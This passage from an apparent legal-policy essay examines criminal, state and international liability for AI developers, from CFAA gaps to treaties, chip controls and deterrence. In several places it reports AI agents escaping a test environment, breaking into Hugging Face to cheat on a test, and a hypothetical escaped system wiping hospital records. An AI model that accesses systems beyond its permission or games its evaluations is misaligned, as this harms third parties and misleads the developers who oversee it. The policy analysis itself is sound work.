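These exclusions do not release a careless business or developer from liability, but they may leave nobody able to pay the victim. If insurers won't cover these losses, any compulsory cover would have to come from another source. Insurers also withdrew from terrorism risk after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer that cover again, with the government sharing the largest losses. A similar scheme for AI should charge developers in advance for the government's share, and charge more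 to those who contain their models less well, because free cover from taxpayers would give the least careful developer the largest subsidy.

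## Criminal punishment of companies and executives

A company can plan for damages and insurance premiums, and a victim may prefer a private deal to a lawsuit, as Hugging Face apparently did. Prosecutors can bring a case even when the victim doesn't want one, and a conviction can send a manager to prison. But according to Mills in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (2026), no prosecutor had filed charges over the Hugging Face break-in by mid-October 2026. Mills attributes this more to a hacking law written for humans than to reluctant prosecutors.

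### Crimes written for people

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that the long reports on OpenAI's incident would "read like a criminal indictment" if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" throughout. Johnson (2026), who quotes Ohm in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that the substitution matters because the main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), requires that somebody intended the unauthorised access. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors should be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until days after the break-in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA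 charge under the present law.

If no person committed a crime, the company usually cannot be convicted either, because its guilt normally depends on a person's. Under American federal law, a company is guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. Under English law, a company is usually guilty only if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within their authority. An AI system's actions do not meet either test, because it is neither an employee nor a manager, and courts do not recognise it as having a state of mind.

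Some lawyers think the CFAA already reaches further. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that it could be reckless to give a highly capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards off and even a restricted route to the internet. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional.

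Their main precedent has the same limit. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers. Robert Morris had not meant to crash them, but he had written the program to get into other people's machines. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, tested their agents in an environment they believed was closed.

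Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know they might. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, also thinks foreseeability is now easier to prove, but doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Calo's doubt seems right under the CFAA, because a developer who knows that one test in a hundred may end in a break-in does not intend the next break-in, although that knowledge helps to prove recklessness.

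President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. An executive order cannot create a crime, and this one addresses people who use AI as a tool. The courts have not settled how the hacking law applies even in the simpler situation where a person asks an AI agent for the access. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) describes a dispute that a federal appeals court heard in June, over whether Perplexity, an AI company, breaks that law when its agent shops on Amazon at a user's request but against Amazon's wishes.

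Britain has much the same problem. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires "intent to secure access". Another section of the Act covers reckless damage, but only if the person knows their act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* therefore asks whether carelessly or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should itself be a crime.

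The gap is much narrower when somebody dies. Under the *Model Penal Code*, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, however the death was caused. If the hospital patient had died, prosecutors could charge the manager who read the engineer's warning with manslaughter, and they would not need to mention hacking. Under the Code, it is also a crime to recklessly put people in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, courts can convict a company because of how its senior management organised the work, without proof that any one manager was guilty. The reckless conduct that goes unpunished is mostly conduct that causes serious damage without killing or clearly endangering anyone, such as exposing a company's credentials to theft.

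Florida prosecutors are trying to apply existing criminal law to a different kind of case. The state's attorney general announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, saying that ChatGPT had given "significant advice" to the man suspected of killing two people at Florida State University, according to a Politico report reposted in *When AI advice enters a murder case* (Currier, 2026). But helping with a murder is normally a crime only if the helper intended to help, so prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had that intention.

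### The system's conduct as the company's conduct

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes changing the rule that makes companies guilty of their employees' crimes. An AI system's conduct would also count as a company's if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct. Existing crimes would then cover what a company's AI systems do, so no new ones would be needed.

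It is unclear whether the July incident would meet both conditions. OpenAI chose the agents' task and could switch them off, but it had lost track of where they were. The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, which left OpenAI with a false score and an expensive investigation. A prosecutor could still argue that the agents were trying to complete the company's task, and that American courts sometimes convict companies for crimes by employees who disobeyed instructions.

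In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, AI liability researcher Slabe (2026) calls the proposal elegant but objects that it ignores precautions, so a laboratory with excellent isolation would be as guilty as one that left the connection open. Slabe also expects the pattern to be hard to prove. The July attack, which involved about 700 agents, shows a pattern by most standards, but a single system wiping a hospital's records once would not.

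### Failure to prevent harm

Slabe's alternative would punish the company for its own failure rather than for the system's behaviour. It adapts section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it, unless the organisation proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

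The AI version has two elements, which the prosecution must prove:

1. An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. The system needs no knowledge or intention.
2. The defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment includes internal use as well as public release.

The company then has a defence if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. In the British model, it must prove this on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that it is more likely than not. If the evidence about its precautions is evenly balanced, the company loses, although it would win in an ordinary prosecution for carelessness because the prosecution would have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

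Reversing the burden of proof has a practical justification, since the company holds the evidence. It would also turn a trial into a public examination of the company's safeguards. However, a court could convict a careful company that kept poor records. That seems tolerable for a company, which cannot go to prison, but much less so for an individual manager. American legislators would have to draft the offence carefully. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed a state to make the defendant prove a defence, but the prosecution must still prove every element of the crime.

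Slabe says that the purpose of offences like these is to change how companies behave, and concedes that they rarely produce convictions. British experience supports the concession. Britain's offence of failing to prevent bribery took effect in 2011, but no jury rejected a company's defence until 2018. That company, Skansen Interiors, was a small refurbishment business that had reported the bribery itself. By 2018 it had no assets, and the judge imposed no penalty.

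A harm threshold of $10 million would probably exclude the Hugging Face break-in, even though the agents came close to models that thousands of organisations download. A separate endangerment offence could cover near misses, but it should require recklessness, because a prosecutor can describe almost any mishap as a near miss.

### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA. It would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

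A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. "Had reason to know" is a negligence standard, which is unusual for a serious crime. That standard hardly matters for a frontier developer, because a company that measures its model's hacking ability cannot deny knowing about it. A trial would mostly concern whether prosecutors could prove that the safeguards were unreasonable.

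The rule for **operators** is less clear. Mills describes it as covering an operator who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes it as requiring the operator to know that the agent *will* recklessly cause the damage. Under the first reading, a small business that rents an agent to sort its invoices could be convicted if the agent recklessly caused damage, because the business knows it is running an agent. Under the second, almost no operator would be convicted. Both readings attach recklessness to the agent, which has no legally recognised state of mind. The final text should require the operator to have been reckless.

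Murphy has said executives could face jail. Published summaries of the bill give no separate scale of penalties, so the CFAA's existing scale would presumably apply. Under that scale, a first offence of recklessly causing damage carries up to five years in prison, usually only if the losses reach $5,000 or the damage is serious in some other way. The bill would let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases.

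| | What the prosecution must prove | Can the company escape by showing it was careful? |
|---|---|---|
| Diamantis | The system did what an existing crime forbids, the company controlled it and benefited, and a pattern of conduct shows a guilty mind | Generally not |
| Slabe | The system caused enough harm, and the company developed and deployed it | Yes, but it must prove its care |
| Hawley and Murphy (developers) | The system caused hacking damage, the developer knew or should have known its abilities, and safeguards were unreasonable | Yes, and the prosecution must prove the lack of care |

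Slabe's proposal is the broadest, since the Senate bill would not apply to a model that helped someone make a pathogen. Bailey doubts that amending the CFAA would help much, because laws of this kind are meant to treat all technologies alike. The bill also faces political resistance. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues on the subcommittee stayed closer to the president's position and stressed competition with China.

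Criminal penalties for AI developers have support in Congress, however. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Senator Hawley's GUARD Act, on chatbots and children, according to his office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The text on the legislation website Bill Sponsor would make it an offence to knowingly or recklessly "design, develop, or make available" certain chatbots. This is a better drafting model than the operator clause because it bases fault on a person's decision to build or release the system.

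### Executives who did not know

A company's leaders may go unpunished even if the company is convicted, especially if nobody told them about the danger. American food and drug law has addressed this problem since *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below strength. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the statute put the burden on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if they were unaware of any wrongdoing.

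In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse and written to him about them. He asked subordinates to deal with the problem, but a second inspection found rodents again. He was fined $250. The Court held that prosecutors need only show that an executive had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive who was powerless to prevent it has a defence.

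Executives can also go to prison. In 2016 an appeal court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an Iowa egg company after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not known the eggs were contaminated.

Under a similar rule for AI, executives would no longer benefit from discouraging bad news. The laboratory's chief executive could not escape liability by saying that the engineer's warning never got past the manager. But the doctrine depends on how Congress wrote the food and drug statute, so courts cannot simply apply it to AI. The doctrine is also harsh. The dissenters in *Dotterweich* objected to convicting a person who had done nothing wrong, and the majority left the hard cases to "the good sense of prosecutors", which is weak protection for someone who could go to prison for years.

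Britain's banking law sets a fairer standard for severe sentences. Since 2016 a senior manager has faced up to seven years in prison for a decision that causes a bank to fail, but only if the manager knew of that risk and their conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that job. Prosecutors appear never to have used the offence. For AI, it still makes sense to impose modest fines on executives who should have prevented a violation and prison sentences on those who knew of a grave danger and went ahead.

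### Postericide

The crimes above deal with harm to particular victims. In *Endangering Humanity* (2017), the political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposes an international crime called *postericide*, which a person would commit by intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the extinction or near-extinction of humanity. McKinnon argues that international criminal law is meant to protect humanity, so it should cover conduct that endangers all of humanity, including future generations.

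The crime would be complete even if nobody died. That is essential, since no court could sit after an extinction. It also fits the view that the wrong is imposing the risk, whether or not harm results. McKinnon developed the idea largely with climate change in mind, but the definition would cover a laboratory that recklessly released an engineered virus or lost control of a very powerful AI system.

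The most serious objection is that the word "fit" does not specify how likely extinction must be. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, far more deaths than most war criminals cause. But nobody can measure such a chance well enough to satisfy a criminal court. If one expert puts it at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in a billion, a judge could hardly be sure that the defendant took a serious risk of extinction.

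Requiring proof of recklessness also favours people who deny the danger. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A prosecutor could use those signatures as evidence that the signatories knew of the risk. An executive who had always sincerely dismissed the danger would have a better defence. Extending the offence to people who should have known of the danger would remove that advantage, but it would also let a court convict someone of one of the most serious crimes for an honest mistake.

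Developers would also argue that their risk was justified because less careful rivals would build the same system anyway. A court would then have to decide whether the world was safer with this developer competing, a strategic question that judges are poorly equipped to answer. Climate cases have the further difficulty that millions of people contribute to the danger and no single company's emissions would cause extinction.

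The International Criminal Court would also need new rules. Its statute normally requires intent and knowledge, so reckless postericide would need an exception, and the court tries individuals but not companies. McKinnon argues convincingly that endangering everyone is a wrong distinct from endangering each person, but the proposed crime is too vague as a rule for developers. A narrower crime could cover specific conduct, such as releasing a modified pathogen from a laboratory without the required containment.

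### Whether prosecution is worth its costs

Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. A court can also put a convicted company on probation and order it to build a compliance programme under supervision. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering programme. It had to pay the Justice Department about $1.8 billion and accept an outside monitor for three years. A regulator could impose most of these measures without a criminal trial, but it could not imprison anyone.

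Prison matters because a fine on the company barely affects the person who makes the decision, as in the earlier example of the manager's bonus. Even a 10% chance of a year in prison would probably deter that person more, and neither the employer nor an insurer can serve the sentence instead.

The biggest drawback of criminal punishment is that it encourages concealment. If each intrusion that Anthropic found in its own records in July could have sent an engineer to prison, the company's lawyers might have advised against the search. Individuals also have a right to silence, so staff who fear prosecution may refuse to speak to accident investigators. The Skansen case will not have reassured companies considering reporting themselves.

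As with fines, a legislature can reduce this drawback by protecting people who report promptly. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI law could go further and bar prosecution when an escape resulted only from negligence and the developer reported it on time. Destroying the logs or hiding the escape should be a crime with a heavy sentence, so that developers always risk more by staying silent than by reporting.

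Criminal liability could also discourage **safety testing**. Cohen and colleagues treat disabled safeguards as part of the evidence of recklessness, so a company could avoid that charge by never measuring what its models can do. The offence should therefore concern poor isolation and monitoring, and a regulator should require the tests. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, the containment they relied on and who approved it. There is good reason to make these records compulsory, since they help show whether a developer was careful or reckless.

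Experts also **dispute the risks**, which can make it hard for a jury to be sure of guilt. Prosecutors can avoid much of that dispute by charging defendants with breaking a clear duty. They charged Cruise over a false report, and a Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, so neither case required proof of how dangerous the technology was. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes a similar approach by listing forbidden traits.

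The AI equivalents would be lying to a regulator, restarting a test after an order to stop, or running a listed test without the required isolation. Prosecutors could prove these offenses from logs and signatures. If the law required the connection to be closed, the manager who read the engineer's message and ran the test on Friday would face prison, even if experts disagreed about the odds of an escape.

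## Reaching developers in other countries

The manager who ran the test on Friday faces prison only if a court can reach them. If the laboratory and the hospital are in different countries, prosecutors in the hospital's country would have to request extradition. This usually requires a treaty and conduct that is a crime in both countries. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have no extradition treaty with each other. The hospital's government could instead make a claim against the laboratory's government or pressure the laboratory.

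### What states owe each other

In the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory seriously injure another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada paid compensation, and the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions.

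The same principle could apply to a government that lets a laboratory run dangerous tests. But the hospital's government would need clear evidence of which system wiped the records, and the other government would have to agree to arbitration, as Canada did. Neither the United States nor China accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so either could refuse.

The International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted general rules under which a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent hazardous activities on its territory from causing significant harm abroad, or at least to minimise the risk. The rules cover a low chance of disaster as well as a high chance of lesser harm, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic escape could qualify. Countries that might be harmed can take part in managing the risk, but they cannot veto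 the activity.

This is a duty of *due diligence*: a state must make a proper effort but does not guarantee success. After a 1986 fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse polluted the Rhine, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry adequately. Weak national law is a poor excuse for failing in this duty. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and arbitrators later criticised Britain for overlooking its duty to amend inadequate laws. By that reasoning, the United States could not defend itself by saying that Congress had never required developers to isolate hacking tests. It would also struggle to claim that it did not know of the risk, because the International Law Commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer would have known, and the Hugging Face break-in was reported worldwide.

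The main limit for AI is that the harm must result from an activity's *physical* consequences. In the Commission's commentary, the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident counts, but the possibility that someone will decide to use the weapons does not. An engineered virus that leaked from a laboratory would count, as would iron that drifted into another country's waters after a release like the one off Haida Gwaii. A criminal's use of a model to attack a hospital probably would not. The escaped system is a harder case because it got out by accident and injured a patient but crossed the border as data.

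The articles are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly only took note of them, as Pemmaraju (2023), formerly the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The International Court of Justice has recognised that the underlying duty to protect other countries' environments is binding, but getting a government into court remains a problem.

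Another set of the Commission's articles generally attributes a private company's conduct to a state only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it, or later adopted it as its own. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006) reprints these articles. If a ministry ordered the break-in, the state would be responsible for it. If the break-in happened during a private test, the hospital's government would have to show that officials in the laboratory's country had failed to supervise the laboratory properly.

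The 1972 Space Liability Convention removes that difficulty for spacecraft. If a space object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay without proof of fault, even if a private company launched it. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

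The convention does not cover AI, but a similar treaty could. Under such a treaty, the hospital's government would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. It would still have to trace the attack, and a computer intrusion may leave less evidence than a satellite does. Another weakness of the convention, which a new treaty should avoid, is that a claims commission's award binds the two states only if both have agreed to be bound.

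Such a treaty would probably do the most good before any accident. The United States has to pay for damage caused by American rockets, which gives it a reason to license launch companies and require them to insure against harm to third parties, as it does. A government that had to pay for its AI developers' accidents would have the same reason to supervise them.

### Markets, chips and sanctions

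A country that cannot win a legal claim can still withhold things that a foreign developer or its government wants.

| Means of pressure | Works best against | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on market access | Developers that want customers in the country | The developer sells nothing there |
| Withdrawal of chips | Developers that need to expand | They have enough chips or another supplier |
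| Withdrawal of cloud services | Developers that rent their computing | They own their data centres |
| Trade sanctions | Governments that protect a careless developer | The other country can retaliate |
| A treaty with inspections | Governments that want assurance about each other | A government can block inspections of itself |

Conditions on market access are the easiest rules to enforce against foreign developers, and the European Union already fines those that sell there. A developer that earns $2 billion a year in a market will usually accept a $300 million safeguard to stay in it. But these conditions don't put pressure on a foreign laboratory that only tests its system internally, because it has no sales to lose.

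Chips give more leverage over such a laboratory, because every large developer needs them and few companies make the best ones. But cutting off a buyer can be hard, as Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, found with the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. US officials were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted restricted chips to China. According to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026), a senator said they requested sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list the following month.

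Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that the company's staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and reported no evidence of diversion. But some equipment was still in boxes, and Nvidia's lawyer halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let them inspect some of the boxes. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips.

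Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Bloomberg found Megaspeed had imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cut-off. That much money would buy roughly 25,000 H100s at about $31,000 each, which could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 115 days. The US government put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its export blacklist only in November 2026, about 17 months after Nvidia's decision. The blacklisting may still leave a loophole for weaker chips, Shilov (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

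The dispute was about where chips went, not whether anyone used them recklessly. Still, a refused inspection is a good reason to cut off a customer's supply, because a supplier can recognise a refusal without judging how dangerous a model is. The supplier should then have to tell its distributors and the government at once, so that the customer cannot buy elsewhere. A government should set this condition, because the supplier loses money each time it cuts off a customer.

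Cutting off a developer's chip supply does not affect the chips it already has, which may last for years. A cloud provider can stop a customer's work within minutes, but the customer may find another provider. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

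Cut-offs of this kind apply to a whole country, so they penalise its careful developers along with its careless ones. They also encourage the country to make its own chips, and once it no longer needs foreign chips, suppliers can't use the threat of withholding them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it can still buy under licence because it is building up its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

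Trade sanctions can pressure a government as well as a company. World trade rules limit them but leave some room for protecting third parties. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that did not make their fishing fleets protect sea turtles. They objected to the discriminatory way the United States applied the ban, not to its purpose, and in 2001 they accepted a revised version. By similar reasoning, a ban on AI services from laboratories that refuse safety inspections would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it applied equally to laboratories in every country, including the one imposing it.

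Sanctions are riskier against a country that can retaliate. China supplies most of the world's refined rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and its disputes with the United States over them remain unresolved. A small country that sanctioned either country would almost certainly suffer more than its target.

### A treaty with inspections

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, has written one of the most detailed draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty that would begin with the United States and China and aim to include every country. The numbers in the draft are the drafters' best guesses.

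| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned, with possible exceptions such as medical AI |
| Further training of existing models with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
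| Keeping computing power above that of 16 H100s in one cluster | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research that makes general AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Controlled or banned |

The ban on training starts at a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, so it would stop careful developers as well as reckless ones. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft also treats any unauthorised activity above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not need to prove what anyone knew or intended.

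The research ban is the most intrusive part, but the computing limits depend on it. The drafters estimate that an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the 10^24 limit. They cite evidence that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about 81 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that training spread across many sites could also make verification much harder.

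Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities. It would then update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors could watch the facilities through cameras, measure their power use, and rerun declared jobs to check that the operator had described them honestly. To monitor research, they could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Member countries would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

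If a country suspected a secret site, it could request a *challenge inspection*. Once the treaty's Executive Council approved the request, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

But the council would at first have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every inspection, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection proceed unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it, but that rule would not work with two members. An AI treaty should instead follow the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which gave each side up to 18 inspections a year without requiring the other's consent to each one.

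The treaty's penalties start with more monitoring, the surrender of hardware, and sanctions. As a last resort, countries could take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizure of chips, and military strikes on data centres. The attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. Other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards.

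The two-member council also weakens the penalties, because it could not find that the United States or China had broken the treaty without that country's consent. Any member could still take Protective Actions without the council's approval, so the main remedy against the two most powerful members would be the most dangerous one. The draft would also allow strikes on countries that never joined, although a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries outside it. The draft relies on self-defence, but most international lawyers do not accept that self-defence covers a threat that is not yet imminent.

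Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) recommends stricter rules for riskier systems, which suggests a better starting point for governments that want to stop recklessness rather than all large training runs. A first treaty might cover only hacking tests run with the model's safeguards off. Each country would declare where its developers run these tests, and foreign inspectors could check that the tests are isolated without seeing the model.

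### Threatening to disable a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes deterrence that does not depend on a treaty. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argues that this already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

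The case for deterrence is that it requires no trust and can influence governments that would never sign a treaty. A state has little reason to spend $100 billion on a project that it expects a rival to wreck. It may even let inspectors in to show that the project is harmless. The threat also gives a government a reason to restrain its most reckless developer, whose work might provoke an attack.

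However, nobody has agreed on what would justify sabotage. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, so a state would have to act on a forecast. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic struggled to decide whether it had passed its threshold for automated research, and a foreign intelligence agency would know much less.

Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is running a destabilising project, and that spies detect 80% of real projects but raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About three-quarters of their alarms would then be false, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects. Better intelligence would help, but a state that fears sabotage has a reason to hide its work or spread it across many sites.

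The most serious danger of sabotage is escalation. A state might see an attack on its data centre as the start of a war, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. Sabotage may also achieve little, because the developer can restart from a copy of the model stored elsewhere, in secret and in a greater hurry. An attack could even cause the accident it was meant to prevent, for example by disabling the software that keeps a dangerous system contained.

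Deterrence is also badly suited to ordinary recklessness. The government under threat may not know that one of its companies left a connection open, and people living near the data centre never agreed to the risk of a strike. Contacting that government by telephone would be a much better first step.

### Talks between the United States and China

At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Trump and Xi established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), confirm this but set no date for opening the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

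On November 10, Bessent described plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

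Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he opposed strong regulation that would suppress AI. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in any military decision that AI makes, AsiaOne reports. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

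Nothing the two governments have announced is enforceable. Their announcements include no duty to report a particular incident, no right to inspect and no penalty for staying silent. Even a well-staffed channel can go unused, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon.

A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. OpenAI took more than a week to realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and California later said the incident fell below its reporting threshold. If the victim had been a hospital in Shanghai, American officials might not have been able to warn Beijing until the damage was done. The channel for warning other governments therefore depends on domestic laws that require developers to monitor dangerous tests and report escapes quickly.

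The two governments could copy a treaty they already belong to. In April 1986, Swedish monitors detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had told its neighbours about the accident. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify affected countries at once of a nuclear accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. An AI version could require a warning within 24 hours of discovering that a system under test had got into computers in the other country. It should name the office that must answer these warnings, and the two governments could test the communication line every month.
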